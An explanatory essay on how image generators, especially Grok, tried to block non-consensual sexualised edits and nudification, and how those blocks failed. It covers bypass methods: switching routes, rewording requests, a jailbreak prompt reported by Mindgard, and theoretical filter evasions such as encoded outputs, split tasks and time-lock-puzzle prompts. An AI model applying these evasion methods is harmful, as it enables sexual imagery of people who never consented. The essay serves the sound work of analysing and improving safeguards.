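ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit immediately and the turban after a change of wording. But when the newspaper asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, both declined. ChatGPT explained that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress exposes the body. Grok called the hijab edit a simple change of clothing and hair, and offered to swap the dress for underwear. That swap belongs in the swimwear row of the table, where a rule about nudity and a rule about consent lead to different decisions.

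A chatbot's account of its own rules is itself generated text and may not describe the block that acted. The Guardian's test used single examples, so it can't show how often each result occurs. Still, what the assistants did and didn't do fits a rule about skin. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a commentary on the test, argues that AI companies borrowed this rule from law and from platforms' moderation practice, where the most developed category is non-consensual intimate imagery.

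The pictures showed no real people, so the consent rule permitted all of these edits. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that Gemini's stated reason for refusing was nevertheless the lack of permission from real people. Either the system could not detect that the woman was invented, or it treats every realistic face as real. Either behavior would protect real people but wrongly block some edits of invented ones.

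The Guardian ran its test after a French member of parliament, Julien Odoul, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear which software made the picture. Such edits were already common on X in January, when WIRED reviewed 500 of Grok's images. According to SmarterArticles, users had removed or added a woman's religious or cultural clothing in about 5% of them.

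Image tools sometimes make forbidden edits that nobody requested, and a filter that looks for forbidden requests would miss them. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, and 22 of them replaced the hijab with invented hair, according to the researcher's letter in the newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026).

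### Fakes with no nudity in them

In August 2026, 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* described a kind of non-consensual picture that had become common on X. Some are real photographs of an actor on a red carpet, edited to make her dress a little more revealing or her figure fuller. Others change her pose. One actor posted her real photographs beside fakes that showed her bending over or with her back to the camera. The fakes contain no nudity or sexual acts, so a block built to detect those would miss them.

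The small size of the change also makes the fakes more believable. Most people assume a pornographic picture of a film star is fake, but she might well have worn a slightly lower neckline. The reporter, who looks at AI-generated images for a living, doubted he would have noticed these while scrolling. Subtle fakes are also easier to make, because a mainstream generator may accept a request that only adjusts a dress, whereas explicit fakes usually require a disreputable site or app, or a small fee. Some of the pictures carried Grok's watermark, but 404 Media didn't count the pictures and couldn't tell where most of them came from.

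Fontana and colleagues counted the kinds of changes in conversations where Grok produced sexualised pictures. Only 42.2% of those conversations included an explicit request to remove clothing or show more skin, while 54.1% involved a sexualised change of outfit and 20.2% a change of pose or angle. In 28.4%, the user named a particular costume and typically supplied a picture of it, as shoppers do with try-on tools. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. The researchers recommend that safeguards judge the whole conversation and the cumulative result, since each step may look innocent.

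That would help with a sequence that ends in a plainly sexual image. It would help less with the red-carpet dress, because the final picture could pass for a real photograph from the same evening, and the harm is that the actor never posed for it.

### A broader rule and what it gives up

A company can avoid having to find the exact boundary by forbidding a broader set of edits that is easier to recognise, such as every edit that exposes a real person, whoever asks. It then doesn't have to establish consent. In January 2026 X announced a rule like this for edits of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Applied to the nine combinations of coat, swimwear and nudity, the broader rule blocks every edit that should be blocked and wrongly blocks only two, the swimwear and nude pictures of a consenting user.

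A ban that applies regardless of consent also affects people who have it. A swimwear shop loses its try-on feature, and a photographer can't edit a model's pictures even with a signed release. Adults who sell sexual pictures of themselves have to find another tool. If the service can't reliably tell real people from invented ones and refuses when unsure, it also blocks some illustrators' work.

Whether this is worth it depends on how the two errors compare. Say a wrong block does harm c and a missed violation does harm h. Blocking a type of request is better on average when q × h > (1 − q) × c, which is the same as

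q > c / (c + h)

If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a wrong block (an invented ratio), the service should block a request whenever more than about 1% of the people making it lack consent. Nudification may harm a victim far more than losing a swimsuit preview inconveniences a shopper, so a broad rule can be right even where nearly everybody asking is honest. For X, where q was around 0.96, almost any ratio would favor blocking.

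But the broader rule would still allow an edit that removes a hijab, if "exposes" has its usual meaning, and many of the altered poses that 404 Media described. To stop those, a service would have to refuse any change to a real person's body, pose or clothing unless it had evidence of consent. The woman who wanted a green raincoat in her holiday photograph would then have to prove who she was. *InstructVVT* recommends requiring consent from the people shown. A service could compare the photograph with a live picture of the user, which would confirm consent for most edits people make to pictures of themselves. This check couldn't confirm that a friend or a paid model had agreed to an edit, and the company would have to process its users' faces to run it.

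## What happened when Grok's undressing feature was restricted

X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes Grok, acknowledged to Canada's privacy regulator that they don't check whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an edit, according to the regulator's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). At the end of December 2025, users began using Grok in public threads on X to undress people in photographs. In January, the companies introduced access limits, among other measures. These are rules about who may use a feature, where, and through which app or page. An access limit doesn't change the model's weights and, by itself, applies regardless of what the user wants a picture of. The companies also added checks on the requests, and journalists and researchers soon tested both the limits and the checks.

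### One model and several ways in

Since July 2025, people have been able to use the same image model, Grok Imagine, in three ways. They can tag the @Grok account in a thread on X, and it replies with a picture that anyone following the thread can see. They can use a chat window inside X, which the commissioner calls Grok on X. They can also use xAI's own app or the website grok.com, together called Standalone Grok. Pictures from the chat window and Standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares a link.

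On 23 and 24 December, X also added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including those that other people had posted. Clicking it took the user to grok.com, so a rule that applied only to the @Grok account would not cover someone who used the button to edit the same photograph with the same prompt.

### The paywall

X Corp. and xAI say they began searching for violating content on 28 December and acted against what they found. xAI dates its first new technical restrictions to 8 January. One of them limited image generation through @Grok to paid X subscribers. On 9 January, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok was directing users on X to subscribe, while the standalone app still made pictures for free. According to TechSpot (2026), the limit stopped free users only when they asked @Grok in public, and they could still edit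 pictures on X's desktop site and in its phone app.

The paywall applied to all clothing edits, whether the user asked for a green raincoat or a bikini. Subscribers could still undress strangers (Futurism, 2026), and critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called the measure "insulting" and "not effective". It does make users easier to trace, because subscribers have given X their payment details, and that may deter some of them. For a free user, the cost of restoring the ability was at most the price of a subscription, and it was close to zero for anyone who opened a different page.

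### What X said it had changed

X's safety team announced wider restrictions on 14 January, in a post quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The team said X had taken "technological measures" so that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X would also block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The team repeated that only subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account.

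The statement was narrower than it sounded:

| Restriction in the announcement | @Grok account | Grok on X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Everywhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| No generating of real people in bikinis or underwear | Where illegal | Where illegal | Not mentioned |
| Images for subscribers only | Everywhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

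Some coverage left out these details. The Bloomberg Law headline *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) describes a block on all of Grok, which X had not promised.

The second row is a regional block, which combines an access limit with a content check. The service has to recognise a forbidden picture or request and work out which country the user is in. The same photograph and instruction can therefore succeed in one country and fail in another, although the model is identical. SWGfL's *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* objected to this regional limit and to protection that arrives only after the abuse.

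xAI later gave the Canadian commissioner a broader account. It said that on 8 January it had stopped @Grok from responding to requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January it had applied the same measures to Grok on X and Standalone Grok, for all users. If that is right, the company did more than it announced. It also changes how to read the tests, because a fake made on grok.com after 14 January would then have passed through a block that was supposed to stop it.

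### Requests that stopped working

The restrictions had an effect, most clearly on the public account. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, collected about 20,000 images that @Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and around half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

Most of that drop must have come before the announcement of 14 January, so the earlier measures are a likelier cause. A paywall alone would reduce the number of pictures, but it's less obvious why it would reduce the share showing people in minimal clothing. The drop fits xAI's statement that it began blocking requests to @Grok on 8 January. Users may also have asked for fewer such pictures once governments and newspapers were watching.

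TechSpot reported that in Britain, where the regional block applied, some requests now produced the reply "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." In the Guardian's test, published on 1 October, Grok also refused to remove a woman's dress, then offered what SmarterArticles quotes as a "less explicit version".

### Three ways for a block to fail

A model may still produce a forbidden picture because the block doesn't cover the app or page the user chose. The rule, or the way the company built it, may also leave out someone it ought to protect. Or the block may cover the request, but the check classifies it wrongly.

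Testers can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time. If the same photograph and instruction fail in one app and work in another, the second app is an open route around the block. If an instruction fails for women and works for men on the same page, the block doesn't cover men. If rewording a failed instruction makes it work with the same photograph on the same page, the check has misclassified the reworded request. A company can close an open route by applying its existing check there, but if the check misclassifies requests, the company needs to improve it everywhere.

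Few of the tests of Grok were this tidy, and most were journalists' spot checks.

### Open routes

On the afternoon of 15 January, the day after the announcement, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button on X. This was a test of the paywall, which failed because it left this route open. The button led to grok.com when X introduced it, which would explain why a limit on the Grok account didn't apply.

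Matthews also quotes Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics. Bouchaud told WIRED that grok.com still let users generate photorealistic nudity in ways that Grok on X did not, and that Bouchaud could upload a photograph there and have the person put in a bikini. AI Forensics made the same comparison in its update of 20 January and described the pictures available through Grok's website and app as far more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures or videos of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

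Bouchaud's comparison between routes is the best evidence that one of them was open. xAI told the commissioner that it had extended its block to the standalone service. If it had done so by the time of the comparison, that route wasn't fully open, but the check there was much weaker. Either way, the user only had to go to another page to reach it.

### Omitted people

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that a few weeks into the controversy, a reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. The Grok app, the chat window on X and the website all complied at no charge, and the website didn't require an account. Grok put him in bikinis and sexual poses and sometimes added nudity that he hadn't requested. It rarely refused, but some pictures came back blurred, so at least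 one check on the output seems to have been running.

The announced rule covered men, since it referred to "real people". If the block protected women but not men, the omission came from how xAI built or tuned it. That is the most likely reading, but Engadget wrote only that Grok had "maybe" stopped undressing women, and the reporter's pictures of himself can't settle the question. To show that the block omitted men, he would have needed to try the same instructions on a consenting woman's photographs, through the same three routes. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the block worked poorly for everyone.

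### Misjudged requests

The Verge had also tested Grok on 15 January, from Britain, using free accounts on X's and Grok's apps and websites. TechSpot reports that Grok could still edit images to undress real women and put them in sexualised poses, often after testers reworded the request. Quartz adds that Grok sometimes refused a request for one kind of revealing clothing but accepted a request for a very similar kind. This suggests that a check was present but misjudged the second request. Because the accounts were free, the results also suggest that users could bypass the paywall. The published reports don't include the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from them.

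Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) described tests by nine reporters, six men and three women, in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The reporters invented stories in which the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

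| Dates of the requests | Requests | Sexualised pictures produced | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output. Here, the reporters judged which attempts succeeded. In 31 of the 45 successes in the first batch, they had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

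Some requests in the first batch may have come before the new restrictions took effect, so the second batch is the better test of the restrictions. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. If nothing had changed and the two sets of requests were equally hard, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The reporters also didn't test requests for full nudity or explicit sexual acts.

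Grok failed to produce a sexualised picture 24 times in all, but only seven of its replies described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of these may have been unexplained blocks, and others ordinary faults.

A service usually can't know whether the person in a photograph consents, but in these requests the user had written that the person did not. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so systems of the time could recognise them.

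It is harder to tell which kind of failure Reuters found. Its reporters used what Reuters calls the Grok chatbot, not the public account, where it saw no such flood of images. X's announcement had restricted Grok on X only in countries where the pictures were illegal, and hadn't mentioned the standalone service. Going by that announcement, at least some of the American tests used a route that X had left open. But if xAI's account to the commissioner is right, the block covered every route from 14 January, and all 29 successes in the second batch were misjudged requests or omitted people.

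There is less doubt about Grok's public account on X, which both versions cover. Fontana and colleagues confirmed that Grok had sexualised real people in 1,526 conversations there from February and March 2026. These conversations are strong evidence that Grok was still misjudging such requests several weeks after xAI said it had blocked them.

### Images still online in the spring and summer

NBC News reviewed public posts on X in April and found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images from the previous month, according to NewsX. Users had got around the safeguards by rewording their requests and by changing the steps they took. An image posted on X may have been made on grok.com, so the posts alone don't show whether the safeguards wrongly allowed a request or the user went through a route that was still unrestricted.

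In June, WIRED found dozens of explicit deepfakes of well-known women, including celebrities and an American elected official, on Grok's own site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered. Social Media Today took the investigation to show that Grok was still generating such pictures on request, but pictures found online in June may date from before the restrictions. Their presence shows that xAI hadn't taken them down, which is a failure of moderation and doesn't by itself fit any of the three kinds of failed block. Any pictures that users made after 14 January would be evidence of an open route or a misjudged request on grok.com.

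### How the companies replied

On 14 January, Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". When Reuters sent detailed questions about its test results, xAI repeatedly answered "Legacy Media Lies". X and xAI didn't say what, if anything, they had changed between the two batches of tests.

They also told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" were to blame for getting past the safeguards with harmless-sounding words, which implies that the checks had misjudged requests. They argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. In March, X Corp. said its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half.

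The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. The figure is also hard to compare with AI Forensics' measurements, because X Corp. counted violations over a period it didn't specify, while AI Forensics measured the share of @Grok's pictures showing minimal clothing, which had fallen by at least four fifths. xAI gave no figures to show that its measures had worked on Standalone Grok. When asked how many harmful deepfakes the service had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to count them.

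### Switching image editing off

The companies had a simpler option, which was to switch off image editing for all users by no longer passing their editing requests to the model. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the company's own engineers can still use the model to edit images. Ordinary users can't get around the restriction by rewording a prompt, because none of their editing requests reach the model.

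Switching off the feature prevents two of the three kinds of failure, omitting people and misjudging requests, because it applies to every person and every request. The third, leaving a route open, is still possible. To avoid it, the company would have to switch the feature off in the @Grok account, the chat window, the app, the website and the edit button, and in any image service it sells to developers.

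Switching off image generation also blocks all the permitted edits. How much that matters depends on what people use the feature for. In nine days around the new year, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% contained sexualised imagery of women. Switching off image generation then would have blocked fewer than three other images for every two sexualised ones. In Fontana and colleagues' sample from February and March, only about 3% of the conversations with images involved a sexualised picture of a real person that the user had asked for, so it would have blocked images in about 32 other conversations for each of those. It would still have been worthwhile if one such picture does more than 32 times as much harm as one lost edit.

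A company could also stop users from editing uploaded photographs but still let them generate new images. That would protect most private people, but it would do less for celebrities and politicians, because a model may be able to draw them from their names alone.

Indonesia blocked all of Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the same a day later, so people there lost access to the chatbot as well as the image model. Both countries later lifted their blocks.

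The Canadian commissioner asked X Corp. and xAI to suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies replied that a suspension wasn't warranted. xAI said it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and was testing a system that would consider the context of a prompt. The companies also agreed to an annual outside audit of all three ways into Grok and to quarterly reports with statistics. When the commissioner published the findings on 11 June, the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards worked, and the complaint remained unresolved.

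By then xAI had stopped people without a subscription from generating pictures or videos in the Imagine tab of Standalone Grok, though they could still make a limited number in its Chat tab.

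## Filters that read the request

xAI said it had improved its detection of clothing requests. This detection is a prompt filter, a check that runs before the model generates anything. Developers build these filters from word lists, classifiers that score a sentence by its meaning, or language models used to identify what the user is trying to get.

To see how these filters work, suppose a dog breeders' club runs an image generator for its members and forbids pictures of cats.

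### Word lists and scores

A word-list filter checks the request for forbidden words and blocks it if any of them appears. This takes almost no computation, and anyone can see why a request was blocked. But the words in a request don't always match what is in the picture.

| Request | Filter that looks for "cat" | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep on a radiator | Blocks | A cat |
| A caterpillar on a leaf | Blocks, if it matches parts of words | No cat |
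| A sofa with no cats on it | Blocks | Probably no cat |
| The animal sacred to the goddess Bastet | Allows | A cat |
| A witch with her usual companion | Allows | Often a cat |
| The window of a cosy bookshop | Allows | Now and then a cat |

The club can let requests for a caterpillar through by matching whole words only. It could also add "Bastet" to the list, but then a member couldn't get a picture of the goddess's temple.

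A classifier works on meaning instead of spelling. A text encoder, the same kind of component that feeds a prompt into an image model, turns the request into a list of numbers, v. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

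Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using requests that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. If the total is 3 for the request about Bastet's animal and −1 for the one about the caterpillar, their scores are 0.95 and 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the first and allows the second. A lower threshold would block more requests for cats, but also more requests for caterpillars.

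Classifiers of this kind depend on large, fixed sets of examples. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, notes that these classifiers handle unfamiliar risky content poorly and adapt badly when the policy changes. If the club decides to ban foxes too, somebody has to collect requests for foxes and retrain the classifier.

In 2023, a team at Johns Hopkins University found prompts that made DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion produce sexual and violent pictures despite their safety filters, according to OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023). Those systems used an older design, in which a fairly simple filter stood between the user's text and the image model. The results can't be used as success rates for the services of 2026, which check requests with much more capable models. But the general weakness has persisted. *Forscher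 knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reports a re-test of commercial systems that found newer models even more vulnerable.

### Language models that judge intent

A provider can give a language model a policy written in ordinary prose, along with the request and perhaps the earlier conversation, and ask whether the request breaks the policy. The club could ban foxes just by adding a sentence. But the policy has to be well written, as *T2I-RiskyPrompt* points out. The rule "no cats" leaves it unclear whether to block a request for a lion, or for a child dressed as a cat.

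In April 2026, OpenAI's image service used special-purpose text classifiers before generation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). By September, when it released Images 2.5, OpenAI was using a language model for policy checks at that stage. It had also trained the monitor that checks both the inputs and the finished picture to reason about the intent behind a prompt.

A language model that judges intent can also refuse permitted requests. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation automatically, using thousands of deliberately difficult conversations with hired attackers. With only the prompt and output filters running, 4.5% of the results broke the rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of the permitted requests. When the chat model in front could refuse as well, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%.

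### Checking an uploaded photograph

A text filter gets little information when most of the request is in a picture. A club member could upload an unfinished pencil sketch of two pointed ears and some whiskers, and write "finish this drawing". The words are harmless, and so is the sketch if the rule only covers finished cats. The filter has to check the two together to predict the result. The same applies to the Grok users who supplied a picture of the costume they wanted.

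The service can also check the upload on its own, for instance to see whether it shows a child. Matching against a database finds only pictures that investigators already know, so unfamiliar ones need a classifier. OpenAI announced such a classifier for child sexual abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026). It gives each picture a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). In early tests by partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer pictures for review while catching the same number of abusive ones.

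An abusive image is forbidden whatever the user writes with it. But nudification more often starts with an ordinary picture, such as a holiday photograph of a clothed adult, which would pass any check that ignored the user's instruction.

### When the words don't give the picture away

The bookshop window, in the last row of the table, poses a different problem from the other rows. Suppose the model puts a cat in 5% of its bookshop windows, depending on the random noise it starts from. As with consent, reading the request more carefully doesn't help, because the request doesn't determine which pictures will have a cat.

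In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, prompts written to produce forbidden pictures often failed to do so. The company wrote 3,112 such prompts for many kinds of forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. In the standard mode, an automatic grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures (22.0%) broke the rules. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before drawing and tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one, the share was 6.7%. The same wording can therefore lead to a forbidden picture in one mode and a permitted one in the other.

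OpenAI also found that its prompt filter would have prevented 77.2% of the forbidden pictures in standard mode, but only 47.8% in thinking mode. A plausible reason is that the thinking model had already made the blatant requests safe, leaving the ones whose wording looked harmless. OpenAI didn't report how often the filter would have wrongly blocked prompts that led to acceptable pictures.

In 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a much more extreme mismatch when it slightly altered an instruction that people had been sharing as a joke. The instruction didn't specify any subject, but ChatGPT responded with sexualised and very violent pictures. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a BBC report from 18 June, describes pictures of nudity, of a bound and gagged young woman, and of people with bloody injuries.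 The people in the pictures were invented adults. Mindgard said its earlier research had produced nude deepfakes of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI told the company it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made with a different method.

Mindgard had reported the joke prompt to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, without much success. After the BBC got in touch, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it has several layers of protection. Mindgard found that the prompt still worked with further small changes to its wording.

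In July, Mindgard reported that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* confirms that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images. But when Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it shared a video of the prompt still working that weekend. SpaceXAI, by then the company behind Grok, didn't respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn that Grok's output may be sexual or violent if users choose certain features or write suggestively.

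Neither report gives a number of attempts, so no success rate can be calculated. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, but Axios doesn't describe a demonstration of that on Grok. The finding shows that a filter can't rely on the forbidden subject appearing in the request. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert not involved in the research, told the BBC that models don't understand intent or context. That seems too broad a claim about filters, since in Reuters' tests other companies' chatbots declined requests that plainly described a lack of consent. But in this case the text stated no harmful intent for a filter to find. The output checks must have missed these pictures too, so better prompt filters would fix only part of the problem.

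### The argument from programs and codes

Companies can improve a filter after each of these failures, but some computer scientists argue that no amount of improvement would make it complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of this argument about language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Most of their argument is about what they call "semantic" filters, which judge what a text means, rather than "syntactic" filters, which only look for patterns, as a word list does.

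Their first argument is that a request can contain a computer program, and a filter must predict what the program will do to decide whether it is permissible. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a program runs a second program and draws a cat if the second one ever finishes. To predict whether a cat will appear, the filter must determine whether the second program finishes, and no method can do that in every case.

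The conclusion follows only if the filter has to judge every possible program correctly and the programs can use unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers and requests are finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They compare filtering in practice to virus detection, which people still do although it can't be done perfectly. The theorem has even less force for nudification, where a request such as "change her dress" isn't a program.

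The second argument concerns outputs and works for texts of limited length. It has these premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, a coded version of it is also forbidden for a user who can decode it.
2. The model can put its answer into any code the user describes.
3. The filter can't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose a filter allows some texts and forbids others. For any allowed text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the allowed one, so the allowed text might be the forbidden one, encoded. By the first premise, the filter should have blocked it. This applies to every allowed text, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing.

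Each step is valid, but the second premise requires a model to follow difficult encoding instructions accurately. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models make mistakes when following such instructions, and suggest that adding tools for running code could remove the obstacle. The argument applies poorly to pictures, because an image generator can't reliably scramble its own pixels according to a user's instructions. A company could also block any output that looks encoded, though this would prevent some legitimate uses. The proof doesn't cover prompt filters, which might block the encoding instructions. However, a prompt filter may then have to predict what complicated instructions will do, which is the problem in the first argument.

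They add a third argument that does apply to prompt filters. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each in a separate conversation, and put the answers together. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can detect this. But the user has to know how the parts fit, and working that out is sometimes most of the difficulty. For example, a model that supplies single letters doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. For image edits, the argument weakens Fontana and colleagues' advice to judge the whole conversation, since a user can start a new one after each small change. But unless the user assembles the result in other software, the last edit still has to produce the forbidden picture, and a check on the output could catch it.

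The proofs by Glukhov and colleagues don't cover some designs, including filters that monitor the model's internal activity. The strict result about outputs also doesn't cover filters that judge the request and the answer together. They still support safeguards, but want companies to treat filtering as a computer security problem, where nobody expects a perfect detector and where access controls and user monitoring limit the damage.

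### A puzzle too slow for the filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a result about prompt filters, assuming that the filter has much less computing time than the model. They consider this assumption realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter.

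The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. One kind asks for the result of squaring a number r over and over, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

r^(2^t) mod n

For r = 2, n = 35 and t = 5, squaring five times and keeping the remainder after division by 35 each time gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and finally 11, which is the answer. The puzzle's maker knows that 35 is 5 × 7 and can use a shortcut. The maker multiplies 5 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 24, replaces the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by 24, which is 8, and calculates 2⁸ = 256, which leaves 11 when divided by 35. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but with a billion squarings and an n hundreds of digits long, the maker still finishes quickly while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring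 needs the previous result.

Ball and colleagues use the puzzle's answer as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, so they have one write an innocent-looking prompt using the encrypted digits instead. They then construct a second model that recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling this prompt from an innocent one.

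The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that there are many different innocent prompts, which the filter must let through. Under these assumptions, for some language models, no prompt filter can work if it runs much faster than the model. The theorem doesn't establish this for all models, or for any model a company has released. The model in the proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues admit, since somebody had to build it to look for hidden requests. They argue that attacks which look artificial in theory have turned up in practice, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

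They also show that even a filter with considerably more computing time fails if the malicious user and the model share a secret key. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too, if the hidden message survives the rewriting. For filters on the output, they construct harmful answers that look exactly like safe ones, but they note that output filtering is trivial wherever harm is easy to recognise. Nudity in a finished picture is usually easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether the person shown consented.

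The theorems show that no filter outside a model works for every possible model. The paper's conclusion, that such filters can't make a model safe, goes further than that. A company that trained its own image generator has good reason to think the generator doesn't solve cryptographic puzzles. The filter in an image service may even understand language better than the generator it protects, while the main proof assumes the opposite.

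The difference in computing time still matters at scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products, or about 6,600 every second. A check on every request has to be fast enough to keep up with that rate, and a check that uses less computing time will usually miss more of the requests that the image model can interpret.

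### Whom a prompt filter stops

A prompt filter does not change the model's weights, so someone who has downloaded them can restore the ability with almost no effort. On a hosted service, the filter stops people who ask plainly and give up after a refusal. That probably includes many people who try nudification on impulse, with a photograph of a classmate and no technical knowledge.

A filter does much less against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 50 gets through, a user who spends a minute on each attempt will need 50 minutes on average. Grok's filters in late January were far weaker. In Reuters' second batch of tests, 67% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate a user needs one and a half attempts on average.

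Penalties can delay a user more than a slightly better filter would. Technopolis News reports that ChatGPT now suspends an account for 24 hours when a user tries to get material that sexualises children, and that repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. If the same suspension followed every failed attempt in the one-in-50 example, the user would wait an average of 49 days for a first success. But the service can only penalise attempts it detects, and a user who can easily open new accounts won't have to wait out the suspensions.

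Users can also copy a wording that worked for someone else. The company can then block that wording for everyone on its service, as OpenAI tried to do with Mindgard's prompt, but the block is effective only until somebody finds a variation that works.

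## Classifiers that check the output, and several blocks together

When Mindgard's altered joke prompt got past OpenAI's filters, the words looked harmless but the pictures were openly sexual or violent. An output classifier checks the finished picture, so it doesn't need to understand the words. In the dog breeders' club, it would allow most pictures of bookshop windows and block the few with a cat in them. The club would have to generate each picture before the classifier could check it.

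### Scores and thresholds

An output classifier scores a picture between 0 and 1 with the same kind of formula as a prompt classifier, but its encoder takes the picture as input instead of the request. A provider can also give the picture and a written rule to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask for a score. Either way, the provider has to choose a threshold and withhold every picture that scores above it.

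The table describes an invented service that makes a million pictures a day. Of these, 2,000 are forbidden pictures whose requests got past the prompt filter.

| Threshold | Miss rate | Forbidden pictures delivered | Wrong-block rate | Permitted pictures blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 600 | 0.01% | 100 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 200 | 0.5% | 4,990 | 27% |
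| 0.1 | 2% | 40 | 4% | 39,920 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 400 more forbidden pictures and 4,890 more permitted ones, or about 12 permitted pictures for each forbidden one. Lowering it further to 0.1 blocks only 160 more forbidden pictures, along with about 218 more permitted ones for each. If missing a forbidden picture is 100 times as bad as blocking a permitted one, 0.5 is the best of the three settings.

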